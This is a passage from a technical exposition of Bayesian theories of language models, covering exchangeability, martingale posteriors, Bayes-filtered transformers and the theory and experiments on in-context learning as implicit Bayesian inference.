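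Sentences are less promising as units, because pronouns and arguments carry over from one sentence to the next. Whole documents are more promising. If a developer shuffles the documents of a training corpus, their order carries no information, and the theorem supplies a θ for the sequence of documents. But that θ is the make-up of the entire corpus, so it is the same for every document and cannot be the topic of any one of them. Applying the theorem to documents gives the kind of variable the theory needs only when all the documents in a sequence share a source, such as one person's letters.

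### Mixtures of ordered sources

Other theorems assume a weaker symmetry than exchangeability and obtain mixtures of more complex sources. *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) considers partially exchangeable processes, in which two sequences have the same probability whenever they begin with the same item and contain each transition the same number of times. A process that keeps returning to its starting point is partially exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains, sources in which each item depends only on the one before. *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* (Zaman, 1986) shows that if a long finite sequence is partially exchangeable and stationary, meaning that the probability of a string does not depend on its position, then short stretches of the sequence are nearly mixtures of Markov chains.

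If the items are words, each source would be a bigram model, which predicts a word from the preceding word alone. The theorem therefore allows a document to have both a hidden variable and some dependence on word order, though not enough for English. For example, "the dog chased the cat and the cat chased the mouse" and "the cat chased the cat and the dog chased the mouse" both begin with "the" and contain exactly the same pairs of adjacent words, so any mixture of bigram models gives them the same probability. Treating the last five or ten words as a single item would remove most such cases, but the sources would need far more parameters.

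The ergodic decomposition requires only stationarity, a weaker condition than exchangeability. A stationary process is ergodic if each string's long-run frequency is the same in every realization. Any stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, in exactly one way. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013) describes the structure that this theorem shares with de Finetti's, in which one extreme process is drawn at random and generates the whole sequence. A single sequence, however long, therefore gives information about only one component. A model needs many documents to learn how common the other components are.

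Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, connects this to topics. In a book picked at random from a library, "bijection" will be frequent if the book is on mathematics, and "fossil" if it is on paleontology. If this difference would persist however long the book went on, the process is not ergodic. Dębowski shows that a stationary process is nonergodic exactly when one can tell from a long enough text which of at least two persistent topics it has. Such a topic is a document variable that is compatible with full grammar.

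Al-Najjar and Shmaya show that, as observations accumulate, a Bayesian's next-step predictions become as good as those of someone who knows the ergodic component, except at a share of steps that shrinks to zero. They also prove that these exceptions are unavoidable in general. A predictor has usually seen the full context only once, so knowing the frequencies of short strings well may not help it predict what follows the full context.

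But stationarity is a strong assumption for documents, because they have openings and endings. "Yours sincerely", for example, is more likely at the end of a letter than elsewhere. Joining documents end to end and starting to read at a random point can restore stationarity. However, the joined stream passes through every topic, so its long-run frequencies are the same in every realization. The stream is therefore ergodic, its decomposition has a single component, and the topic becomes a hidden state that changes over time. The theorem gives the topic as θ only if each document is infinitely long.

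The theorem's θ may also be too large to learn. Dębowski's Santa Fe process consists of pairs, each with a number k that identifies a fact and a bit Z_k that gives its value. The process draws the numbers independently, with probability proportional to 1/k^α for some α above 1. A fair coin flip sets each bit once for the whole text, so if fact 17 has the value 1, it has that value every time it comes up. θ is the infinite list of bits. The number of facts a reader can infer from n pairs grows roughly as n^(1/α), or √n if α is 2. The ideal predictor incurs one bit of loss the first time each fact appears, so the extra loss from not knowing θ grows without limit, whereas with a thousand equally likely sources it stopped at about ten bits.

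### The detective story

The murderer's identity in a detective novel, like a fact in the Santa Fe process, stays fixed within a text and varies between texts. But the novel has none of the symmetries. Shuffling its words would preserve the genre and the characters' names but not who killed whom, since "the butler killed the countess" and "the countess killed the butler" have the same word counts. Its chapters are not exchangeable, a mixture of bigram models could not capture how the clues fit together, and the text is not stationary because the confession comes near the end.

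Even so, the culprit can serve as a document variable without de Finetti's theorem. If θ is the culprit named in a novel's last chapter, the mixture formula follows from the law of total probability, and the ideal predictor's probabilities on every page determine a posterior over the suspects.

θ can be useful for representing the distribution over texts without being a cause of them, though. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) suggests that the reality described in a text is mostly created at random during the writing and recalled afterwards. A novelist who works this way may not have chosen the murderer by the end of chapter three. The posterior over suspects is already well defined at that point and correctly predicts how such novels tend to continue, but the murderer's identity could not have influenced the first three chapters because it had not yet been decided.

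## Martingale posteriors

In the detective story, θ was the culprit named in the last chapter, so anyone with the whole novel can look it up. A reader who has only the first three chapters is uncertain about θ because the other chapters are missing. With an ideal predictor of such novels, this reader could generate the missing chapters a thousand times and count how often each suspect is the culprit. The proportions would approximate the posterior over suspects.

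In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) build a theory of inference on this idea. They argue that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations, since a statistician who had the entire population would know the quantity of interest exactly. They develop the theory for data such as repeated measurements, where order does not matter, and only sketch how it might extend to other data. The method needs a predictor but no explicit prior or list of sources, so it also suits trained networks, which provide nothing readable except their predictions.

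### The procedure

The method requires a rule that gives the probability of the next item after any sequence, and a way to compute θ from complete data. For example, θ may be the fraction of heads, a median or the slope of a fitted line. Fong and his co-authors call the procedure predictive resampling:

1. Start with the n observed items.
2. Sample the next item from the rule's prediction and add it to the data as if it were real.
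3. Repeat step 2, with an updated prediction each time, until there are N items, where N is much larger than n.
4. Compute θ from all N items, observed and simulated.
5. Go back to the original n items and start again, many times over.

The collected values of θ are draws from the martingale posterior. For a language model, steps 2 and 3 are ordinary text generation. If the real population has only N items, stopping at N causes no error. Otherwise N has to be large enough that θ has almost stopped changing.

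θ does not have to be a parameter of any source. A median is a property of the data, and nobody supposes that it generated them. The procedure therefore works even if θ is not a cause.

### Ten flips of a coin

Suppose a coin has come up heads 7 times in 10 flips, and the prior over its bias is uniform. By the add-one rule, the probability of heads next is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 8/12. Now simulate one flip. With probability 8/12 it is heads, and the next prediction is 9/13. With probability 4/12 it is tails, and the next prediction is 8/13. The average is

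(8/12)(9/13) + (4/12)(8/13) = 104/156 = 8/12

The average has not changed because the flip came from the predictor itself and carries no news about the coin. But individual continuations spread out as they get longer:

| Simulated flips | Average probability of heads next | Standard deviation across continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.036 |
| 12 | 0.667 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.124 |
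| 450 | 0.667 | 0.129 |
| 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.130 |

Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior, Beta(8,4), where Beta is the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet distribution. This posterior has mean 8/12 and standard deviation 0.131. Long simulations that use only next-flip predictions recover the whole distribution.

A single prediction cannot distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data can remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it cannot. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands the same way, but is equally likely to be all heads or all tails. Both coins have a probability of 1/2 for heads on the first toss. In long simulations, the fair coin gives about half heads every time, while the other gives all heads or all tails. The fair coin's uncertainty is aleatoric,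 while the other's is epistemic because one toss shows how it will always land.

The choice of prediction rule acts as a prior. The Bayesian bootstrap, an older method that Fong and his co-authors treat as a special case, gives each outcome a probability equal to its frequency so far. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it gives heads a probability of 0.7, and the frequency of heads in long simulations approaches a Beta(7,3) distribution. After 10 heads in 10 flips, it would simulate only heads and leave no uncertainty. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026), which lists extensions of martingale posteriors to time series and mixture models, calls the method "prior-free", but only in the sense that nobody writes down a prior on the parameter.

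### The martingale property

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Let P_i(A) be the probability, after i items, that the next item falls in the set A. A rule has the martingale property if

E[P_{i+1}(A) | x₁, …, x_i] = P_i(A)

for every A and every i, where the average is over a next item drawn from P_i.

The property is appropriate for items like coin flips or question-answer pairs. Even the ideal predictor violates it for single words, because "Etna" is very likely right after "Mount" and much less likely one word later. The ideal predictor's posterior over a document variable is still a martingale, because simulated text is no more informative on average than a simulated flip.

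Joseph Doob's work in the 1940s and 1950s explains why the simulations converge. The variances of a martingale's successive moves add up, and because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, their total is bounded. The moves must therefore shrink toward zero, and the probability approaches a limit in each continuation. Doob also proved that if θ is drawn from the prior and the data from the distribution θ specifies, the posterior mean of θ converges to θ with probability one, provided that different values of θ give different distributions. Simulating from a Bayesian's predictions therefore gives limits that follow the ordinary posterior. Fong and colleagues can drop exchangeability because Doob's argument uses only the behavior of the predictions, not the symmetry under reordering from which de Finetti's theorem obtains θ.

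Martingale posteriors replace exchangeability with the requirement that the sequence be conditionally identically distributed. Given the items so far, every future item must have the same distribution, however far ahead it is. This condition is equivalent to the martingale property. Every exchangeable sequence meets it, because swapping the next item with a later one changes no probabilities.

The martingale property does not imply exchangeability. For example, suppose a rule replaces the probability of heads, p, with 0.9p + 0.1 after heads and with 0.9p after tails. The average new value is 0.9p + 0.1p = p, so the rule has the martingale property. But starting from p = 1/2, tails-heads-heads has probability 0.1136 and heads-heads-tails has probability 0.1114, so the order of the flips matters. The influence of old flips decays exponentially under this rule, as in Clarkson and Robinson's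 cache.

The same rule shows that the martingale property guarantees little. Each flip moves p a tenth of the way towards 0 or 1, so p can converge only to 0 or 1. Starting from p = 2/3, two thirds of continuations eventually produce only heads and one third only tails. The martingale posterior exists and its mean equals the current prediction, but it would be an absurd conclusion about an ordinary coin.

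### Sequence models as Bayesian models

Ye and Namkoong apply this view to neural networks. They claim that any exchangeable sequence model is already a Bayesian model, because its next-item probabilities determine a prior, a likelihood and a posterior. They call this observation "tautological" and credit it to de Finetti. Pretraining then amounts to empirical Bayes, which chooses a prior by how probable it makes the observed data, and generation amounts to sampling from the posterior. In their example, a model takes a patient's answers to some questions in a psychiatric interview and simulates the rest. The differences between the simulated interviews measure the remaining uncertainty about the patient's condition.

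The claim holds only for exchangeable models, which transformers are not by default. The best of Ye and Namkoong's three remedies was to change the causal mask, which controls which earlier positions the network can attend to. They measured the divergence between the simulated and exact posteriors, and the changed mask gave large gains with 41 times fewer parameters.

In a 2025 follow-up, Mittal, Namkoong and colleagues argue that such masks do not achieve exchangeability, only the weaker condition that each prediction is independent of the order of the earlier items. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip and 0.9 on every later one. Its predictions ignore the order of earlier flips, yet it gives tails-heads a probability of 0.45 and heads-tails only 0.05. It also violates the martingale property, since its probability of heads is certain to jump from 0.5 to 0.9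 after one simulated flip. In the paper's synthetic tests, these masks needed more computation than the standard causal mask and performed worse. The case for building order-independence into the network is therefore weak, though both groups tested only simple artificial problems.

### Reading the posterior of a transformer

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses the sampling procedure, under its older name of predictive Monte Carlo, to find out what prior and posterior a network has learned. A Bayes-filtered transformer is one trained on sequences for which the experimenter first draws θ from a chosen prior. Continuations from a prompt give the network's posterior, and continuations from an empty prompt give its prior.

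One small transformer was trained on flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases and then given 32 flips with 5 heads. The fractions of heads in 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each closely followed the exact posterior, Beta(6,28). With an empty prompt, the fractions followed the uniform prior.

They also trained networks on draws from urns with balls of 12 colors, on linear regression and on Markov chains with 10 states. When training used only a few tasks (eight urns, eight regressions or four chains), the recovered prior matched those tasks rather than the wider population they came from. On prompts from the training tasks, the recovered posteriors agreed with the exact ones, though less clearly for Markov chains. As the number of training tasks grew, the posterior moved towards the one for the whole population.

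The regression network gave a less clear result when the prompt came from a task outside its training set. The samples matched neither the posterior over the eight training tasks nor the posterior for the population. Aswadi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the network had some third posterior or its predictions violated the conditions that make the samples meaningful. Their other results are convincing because they could compare the samples with an exact posterior. Anyone using the method to discover an unknown posterior could not make that comparison.

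Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, avoid simulation altogether. Let g_k be the predicted probability of heads after k real flips. They show that, for long contexts and under certain conditions, the posterior of θ is approximately normal with mean g_n and variance V_n/n, where

V_n = (1/n) Σ_k k² (g_k − g_{k−1})²

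The k-th flip moves the prediction by roughly 1/k times the difference between the outcome and the prediction. Multiplying by k recovers that difference, and averaging the squares estimates the variance of a single flip. For the ten flips in the coin example, ordered HHTHHTHHTH, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the exact value of 0.13. The approximation was close for a transformer trained on coin flips, after 200 flips.

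We can then separate the two kinds of uncertainty by subtracting the posterior variance from the total variance. In the coin example, the next flip has a total variance of (8/12)(4/12), or 0.222. The posterior variance, 0.017, is the epistemic part, and the other 0.205 would remain even if we knew the coin's bias.

### When simulated continuations drift

A trained network only approximates the ideal predictor, so its average prediction may shift slightly with each simulated item. These shifts can accumulate because the network conditions on its own output. In the coin example, a shift of 0.0003 per flip would be hard to notice, but over 450 flips it would add up to 0.135, slightly more than the standard deviation of the posterior. The simulations would then reflect the network's errors as much as its uncertainty about the coin.

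Nagler and Rügamer found in 2025 that TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables to predict a missing column, violates the martingale property. They kept its first prediction and then switched to a hand-built updating rule that satisfies the property exactly. This prevents drift, but most of the simulation then comes from the rule rather than the network.

Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, use TabPFN throughout. They extend a table by copying the input columns of a randomly chosen existing row, sampling the response from TabPFN and adding the new row. After 500 steps, they fit a regression to the whole table and record its coefficients as one draw of θ. They argue that the martingale property is sufficient but not necessary, because the method only requires the long-run frequencies in each continuation to converge. To check this, they track the average distance between the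 coefficients from the original table and those from the extended one, which should level off above zero. It did so within 500 steps in most of their 30 test settings, and within 1,000 in the rest.

They also measured how often regions meant to contain the true coefficients 95% of the time did so. Coverage was 87% to 100% on 19 real datasets, but only 78% to 91% on synthetic binary data. These are good results for a rule that violates the property. However, the distance check can detect only continuations whose coefficients keep moving. If the coefficients drift to a wrong value and stay there, the distance also levels off. Comparing the average endpoint with the starting prediction would expose such a shift.

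Fortini and colleagues weaken the theoretical requirement by allowing predictions to drift, provided that the signed sum of the remaining shifts shrinks to zero fast enough. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel. They could calculate the drift exactly for transformers trained on coin flips, because each flip has only two outcomes. Networks trained for 600 and 50,000 steps both appeared to meet the conditions, although the 600-step network had some visible bias. Both failed a stricter condition that ignores the signs. The researchers could not run this check on TabPFN because sampling noise would hide the drift.

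Their error bands for TabPFN were unreliable with little data. On simulated count data, bands meant to contain an entire curve 95% of the time did so in 48% of trials with 200 observations and in 96% with 1,000. Coverage for Nagler and Rügamer's method fell to 0% on the same data, although the method has the martingale property exactly.

Language models are harder to use in this way. Falck, Wang and Holmes found that the models' predictions from examples in a prompt violate the martingale property, and Ng and colleagues add that these predictions, unlike TabPFN's, change with the order of the examples. In a long continuation of ordinary text, a model may also finish one document and start another, as its training text often does. This can be a correct prediction of the training data, but the new document gives no information about the original document's θ, and a θ computed from the whole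 continuation would mix the two.

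## Inferring the task from a prompt

Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", a large language model will probably continue with "Polish". The prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities, and the model's weights do not change as it processes the text. Xie and colleagues proposed their theory to explain this in-context learning. They treat the task as a document variable. A model must infer the pattern of a biography to predict biographies well, and it infers the pattern of a prompt in the same way.

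A prompt that lists unrelated examples is very improbable under the training distribution. In a real biography, "German" is more likely to lead to "physicist" than to "Mahatma Gandhi". The ideal predictor does well on average over documents from the training distribution, but this doesn't guarantee that it does well on such a prompt. Most of the theory is about why the posterior should settle on the right θ anyway.

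### Documents and prompts in the theory

Each source is a hidden Markov model (HMM) whose hidden state changes from token to token. The concept θ is drawn once per document and sets the transition probabilities between hidden states.

A prompt contains n examples that share one concept, θ*, followed by a test input without an answer. Each example has k tokens, of which the first k − 1 are the input and the last is the answer. The example's first hidden state comes from a starting distribution specific to the prompt, and the HMM for θ* then generates the rest. A delimiter, such as a newline, separates the examples. Transitions within an example are therefore ordinary for θ*, and unnatural transitions occur only between examples.

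The proof needs several assumptions:

- Certain hidden states always emit the delimiter, and no other state ever does. A newline therefore reveals that the source is in one of these states.
- There are limits on how likely the delimiter is under a rival concept and how unlikely it is under θ*. Otherwise the formatting of the prompt could count as strong evidence for the wrong concept.
- After a delimiter, the source for θ* starts its next stretch of text in nearly the same way as the prompt starts its examples.
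- θ* is one of the pretraining concepts, and it gives every transition between hidden states a positive probability. This ensures that the prompt is possible under θ*, since Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero.

### The likelihood-ratio argument

The posterior weight of a rival θ relative to θ* is

p(θ | prompt) / p(θ* | prompt) = [p(θ) / p(θ*)] × exp(n r_n(θ))

where

r_n(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

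is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r_n(θ) approaches a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

If the examples were independent under each source, their likelihoods would multiply, and r_n would approach the expected log ratio for one example. But an HMM carries its state across the newline, so earlier examples can affect the probability of the next one. The delimiter assumptions limit this effect to a constant factor per example. Xie and colleagues then show that

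lim r_n(θ) < −Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) + ε_start + ε_delim

The sum runs over the k tokens of an example. KL_j is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prompt's distribution for token j and the rival's, which is the average evidence that token j gives against the rival. ε_start accounts for the unusual way examples begin, and ε_delim accounts for the delimiters.

The distinguishability condition requires the evidence to exceed the mismatch for every rival:

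Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Theorem 1 states that, under this condition and the assumptions above, the ideal predictor's most likely answer becomes the most likely answer under the prompt's own distribution as n grows. Its error rate is then as low as any predictor's could be. The theorem covers only the top answer, so the predictor's probabilities may still be somewhat wrong.

Suppose each token provides 0.2 nats of evidence against a rival (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit, about 1.44 bits) and the mismatch is 1.5 nats per example. Five-token examples provide only 1.0 nat each, so they fail the condition, and adding more of them doesn't help because each one adds another 1.5 nats of mismatch. Examples must be at least eight tokens long to meet the condition. Ten-token examples provide 2.0 nats each, so in the long run the rival's odds shrink at least as fast as exp(−0.5n),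 a factor of about 0.007 after ten examples.

In-context learning can still work when the condition fails, because the mismatch terms describe the worst case. A jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable under every concept, and the improbability they share cancels in the ratio. The worst case can also be very pessimistic. ε_start is log(1/c), where c is the smallest probability that θ* assigns to any starting state. With 100 hidden states, c is at most 1/100, so ε_start is at least 4.6 nats. With a million states, it is at least 13.8 nats. Real models often learn from examples of a few words, so the condition is probably much stricter than necessary.

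### Rivals that are too similar to rule out

If a rival fails the condition, the total evidence against it over all k tokens is no more than the mismatch. Suppose this evidence is 1.5 nats, spread evenly over 50 tokens. The answer token then contributes only 0.03 nats, so the rival predicts nearly the same answers as θ*, and confusing the two does little harm.

Theorem 2 makes this precise for concepts that vary continuously, if a small change in θ affects the predictions at all positions by similar amounts. The divergence at the answer then falls as 1/(k − 1). Theorem 3 drops the continuity condition but averages over test inputs of random length.

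Xie and colleagues conclude that the excess error falls roughly as 1/k, where k is the length of each example. This is slightly optimistic, because their formula for converting divergence into error behaves like a square root when the divergence is small. If long examples are made four times longer, the divergence might fall from 0.1 to 0.025 nats, but the upper bound on the excess error would only halve, from 0.44 to 0.22.

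The requirement that evidence be spread out also matters. Suppose one task is to label film reviews "positive" or "negative" and a rival task swaps the two labels. The reviews are the same in both, so only the labels distinguish the tasks, and longer reviews do not help to tell them apart.

### The GINC experiment

To test the theory on trained networks, Xie and colleagues generated a synthetic dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Its hidden states combine one of ten entities, such as a person, with one of ten properties, such as nationality. A fixed table gives the token for each combination. The entity tends to persist from one token to the next, while the property changes according to one of five concepts, each with its own table of transitions between properties.

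They trained small transformers and LSTMs to predict the next token, then tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens. Accuracy generally rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. These are the results for 64 examples of 10 tokens, with 95% intervals over five training runs:

| Network | Parameters | Loss, 50-token vocabulary | Accuracy (%) | Loss, 150-token vocabulary | Accuracy (%) |
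|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29M | 1.50 | 60.2 ± 5.7 | 1.45 | 92.8 ± 1.9 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85M | 1.33 | 81.2 ± 7.1 | 1.28 | 98.4 ± 0.4 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115M | 1.33 | 84.7 ± 3.4 | 1.28 | 98.1 ± 0.5 |
| LSTM | 28M | 1.35 | 95.8 ± 1.1 | 1.31 | 99.2 ± 1.1 |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because a token then reveals more about the hidden state.

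With the 50-token vocabulary, the 12- and 16-layer transformers have the same validation loss but different accuracies. Xie's team suggest that size may improve in-context learning in ways the loss does not capture, but the accuracy intervals overlap and the difference disappears with the 150-token vocabulary. The LSTM is better evidence that a model with worse loss can be more accurate in context. Its loss was slightly worse than that of the two larger transformers, yet it was far more accurate with the small vocabulary, perhaps because an LSTM's running memory resembles the state of an HMM.

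The team also changed the training data. A 4-layer transformer trained on only one concept did not improve with more examples in the prompt. Another trained on random transitions did not improve either, although it had seen every possible pair of adjacent tokens. The mixture of concepts therefore matters, and exposure to varied transitions is not enough.

In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. This is consistent with the theory, which assumes that θ* is among the training concepts, but it makes the theory less useful for explaining how a model learns a new task. Five training concepts are few enough to memorize, and networks trained on more varied tasks may generalize better, as the Bayes-filtered transformers in the previous section did.

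Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples. The researchers tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. An ideal predictor could show some order effects, since the HMM carries a little information across delimiters. But this test used the 4-layer transformer, the least accurate network, so much of the variation may be network error. In another version of GINC, with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none. The researchers tentatively suggest that the unnatural prompt format is a distraction at first.

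"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" includes one small test on a real language model, GPT-3, using the passage-completion benchmark LAMBADA. With five examples of 500–600 characters, accuracy on short test passages was 70.7%, against 69.8% with five examples of 200–300 characters. Repeating the five short examples to match the length of the longer ones gave 69.6%. These results fit the theory, but a difference of about one point is weak support.

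### Why low loss is not enough

The theorems describe a predictor that fits the training distribution exactly. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prove that fitting it almost exactly does not guarantee in-context learning. They start from the same mixture of HMMs and swap the probabilities of the two most likely answers, but only after certain long prompts. The altered predictor gives the wrong answer after these prompts, but the prompts are so rare that the expected loss barely changes.

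For example, suppose such prompts make up one in a billion documents, and the correct answer has probability 0.9 and the runner-up 0.05. A model that swaps these two probabilities has about 2.5 nats more expected loss on each of these prompts, or 2.5 billionths of a nat per document on average. No measurement of pretraining loss would detect this. Reizinger and colleagues call the property ε-non-identifiable, meaning a model can come within any chosen distance ε of the true distribution and still lack it.

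The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find one. It also constructs a different predictor for each prompt length. The paper concludes that language models learn in context partly because of inductive biases, tendencies of the architecture and training method to favor some solutions over others that have the same loss.

Researchers demonstrated the role of inductive biases in a simpler case by training transformers on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. They then gave the models prompts that break this order, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completed strings still had equal numbers of a's and b's. On average, 43.7% did, although the training loss does not depend on how a model completes these prompts. Models trained with extra data that encouraged or discouraged balanced completions reached the same test loss but produced balanced strings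 at very different rates. This experiment does not test in-context learning, but it shows that models with equal loss can behave very differently on unusual prompts. The LSTM and transformers trained on GINC show a milder version of the same effect.

The objection weakens the argument that a trained model will behave like the ideal predictor. The Bayesian theory explains why in-context learning is the right behavior for a predictor of documents with hidden concepts. We also need to know how a network generalizes to explain why it behaves this way on prompts it has almost never seen.

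### Finite prompts

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) extends the theory to finite prompts and to mixtures of sources other than HMMs. It uses the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework, in which a learner must come within a chosen error of the best possible classifier, with a chosen probability. Wies, Levine and Shashua prove that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as these requirements become stricter. As before, each example multiplies the odds in favor of the right concept.

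The result allows for imperfect pretraining, but it assumes that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones in every context, including prompts that almost never occur. Low average loss does not ensure this, because a model can still make large errors on rare prompts. Reizinger's altered predictor violates the assumption.

The assumptions that Wies and colleagues call mild are quantitatively demanding. Their main lemma requires the divergence between the right concept and every rival to exceed 8 log(1/(c₁c₂)), where c₁ is at most 1 and measures how independent the text is on the two sides of a newline, and c₂ is a lower bound on the probability of any character in any context. With an alphabet of 100 characters, c₂ cannot exceed 0.01, so the divergence must exceed at least 36.8 nats. At 0.2 nats per character, each example would need to be about 184 characters long.

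### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues found that models' accuracy barely fell when the correct labels in prompts were replaced with labels chosen at random from the same set. This result is a puzzle for accounts of in-context learning, because wrong labels ought to mislead a model that learns a task from examples.

A lemma by Wies and colleagues holds even when the prompt's labels are randomly flipped, because the inputs alone provide enough evidence to identify the task. They take this as support for the view that a prompt mainly identifies a task the model already knows. But the lemma holds partly because it requires a divergence between tasks large enough to exclude the difficult cases. A one-character label can contribute at most log(1/c₂) to that divergence, no more than an eighth of what the lemma requires, so the lemma cannot apply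 if the mixture also contains the same task with its labels swapped.

Suppose a prompt's task could be either normal film-review labeling or the same task with the labels swapped. The normal task gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the swapped task gives it 0.1, and the normal task is a thousand times as likely beforehand. Random labels are right about half the time, so they favor neither task on average, and the model keeps labeling reviews correctly. If all the labels in the prompt are swapped, then by Bayes' rule each example divides the odds of the normal task by nine. Those odds fall to about 1.4 to 1 after three examples, and after four the swapped task is more likely.

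Suppose there is also a third task, again a thousand times less likely than the normal task, in which the labels are random, with probability 0.5 each. Random labels favor this task over the normal one by a factor of about 1.67 per example, so it becomes the more probable of the two after about 14 examples. An ideal predictor with this prior would therefore still favor the normal task after a short prompt with random labels, but not after a long one. How robust a model should be to random labels depends on its prior, so Min's finding is compatible with the theory but not strong evidence for it.

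Later work found that labels matter more than the first result suggested. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* that Min's conclusion was "not entirely accurate" in their tests. Wei and colleagues, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), swapped labels consistently. Small models largely ignored the swap, but large models could follow it, like the ideal predictor in the example. The small models may have had a stronger prior for the usual task or made poor use of the evidence, and we can't tell which from their accuracy alone.

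### Choosing examples by what they reveal about the task

If a model infers a concept from its prompt, the best examples should be those that make the right concept most probable. Wang's team built a selection method on this idea, having described language models as implicit topic models in an earlier version of the paper. They worked with GPT-2-large and proceeded in two steps:

1. For each task, add ten new tokens to the vocabulary and train only their embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model. Training adjusts these "concept tokens" until placing them before an input (or, for some tasks, a label) helps the model predict the other. They serve as a stand-in for θ.
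2. For each of 100 candidate examples, calculate how probable the concept tokens are after the example, relative to those of other tasks. Keep the four examples with the highest scores.

The researchers then gave the chosen examples to other models as ordinary prompts. Averaged over eight GPT models and eight text-classification datasets, accuracy was 12.5% higher in relative terms than with randomly chosen examples, equivalent to a rise from 56% to 63%. Scoring the examples with random existing tokens instead of the trained concept tokens gave no gain, so the improvement depended on the task information captured in training.

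The chosen examples also helped with GSM8K, a set of math word problems. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose the examples, its own accuracy rose from 11.4% to 19.3%, and ChatGPT's rose from 76.5% to 81.2%. The test used only 200 problems, so the ChatGPT gain could be due to chance.

The transfer between models is the most interesting result because it suggests that how informative an example is depends largely on the task and the training text. But the transfer does not establish that the models compute a posterior. For sentiment, the chosen examples tended to be longer and more complex, and their labels were usually balanced. Such examples could help under almost any theory of in-context learning.

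Wang and colleagues also found that the order of the examples they chose made little difference on most datasets. They suspect that order matters mainly when the examples are poorly chosen. This would fit a Bayesian account in which strong evidence about θ outweighs the small effects of order.

One of their theoretical claims is too strong, however. They state that an in-context classifier matches the best possible one only if its posterior puts all its weight on the right concept. As Theorem 1 illustrates, the top answer can be right with less weight on that concept, because a small weight on other concepts cannot overturn a clear margin.

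### New tasks from familiar parts

Networks trained on GINC failed on unseen concepts, but users routinely ask language models to do tasks that probably never appeared in training. In *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023), Hahn and Goyal argue that a model can do such tasks by recombining operations it learned from text. For example, giving the first letter of a country's capital combines finding the capital with finding a first letter. They derive a bound showing that in-context learning follows from ordinary next-token prediction if the training text has enough compositional structure.

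θ is now a combination of parts instead of an entry in a fixed list, so a task can be new to the model and still have a usable prior. For example, if each operation has a prior probability of 1/1,000 and the probabilities multiply, a task made of two operations has a prior of one in a million. By the bound in the first section, not knowing the task then adds at most about 20 bits to the ideal predictor's total log loss, however many examples follow.

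Elmoznino and colleagues also use a family of HMMs in which each value of the latent variable sets the parameters of one HMM. Hahn and Goyal trained transformers on synthetic compositional text and found results consistent with their theory. The theory offers a plausible way to avoid assuming that θ* appeared in training, but it explains new tasks only if training on real text gives the network something like a compositional prior.

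### How accuracy grows with the number of examples

Arora and colleagues, in *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning* (2024), use the theory to predict the shape of a learning curve. Let ρ_m be the prior probability of task m and p_m the probability that it typically gives to an example. After n examples, the posterior weight of the task is proportional to ρ_m p_m^n, so the expected probability of the next example is

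Σ_m ρ_m p_m^(n+1) / Σ_m ρ_m p_m^n

They also multiply n by an efficiency coefficient, since a real model may extract less from each example than exact inference would.

Suppose the intended task has a prior of 0.01 and gives each example a probability of 0.8, while the default task has a prior of 0.99 and gives each example a probability of 0.2. The predicted probability of the next example is 0.21 with no examples, 0.28 after two, 0.63 after four and 0.79 after six. Making the intended task's prior odds 16 times smaller would delay this rise by only two examples, since each example multiplies the odds by four. This may explain why many examples in a prompt can bring back behavior that later training has suppressed. Arora's team reported that their fitted curves predicted when the suppressed behavior would return. The fits were about as accurate as those of existing scaling laws with no Bayesian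 interpretation, so they are not strong evidence that the models are Bayesian.

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model selects the single most probable concept instead of averaging over all of them. In the example, selection would raise the probability from 0.2 after three examples to 0.8 after four, while averaging would raise it from 0.44 to 0.63. Both can therefore produce a fairly sudden improvement, and distinguishing them requires the probabilities near the transition. Theorem 1 cannot distinguish them because their predictions agree once one concept has nearly all the weight.

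### Kernel regression and induction heads

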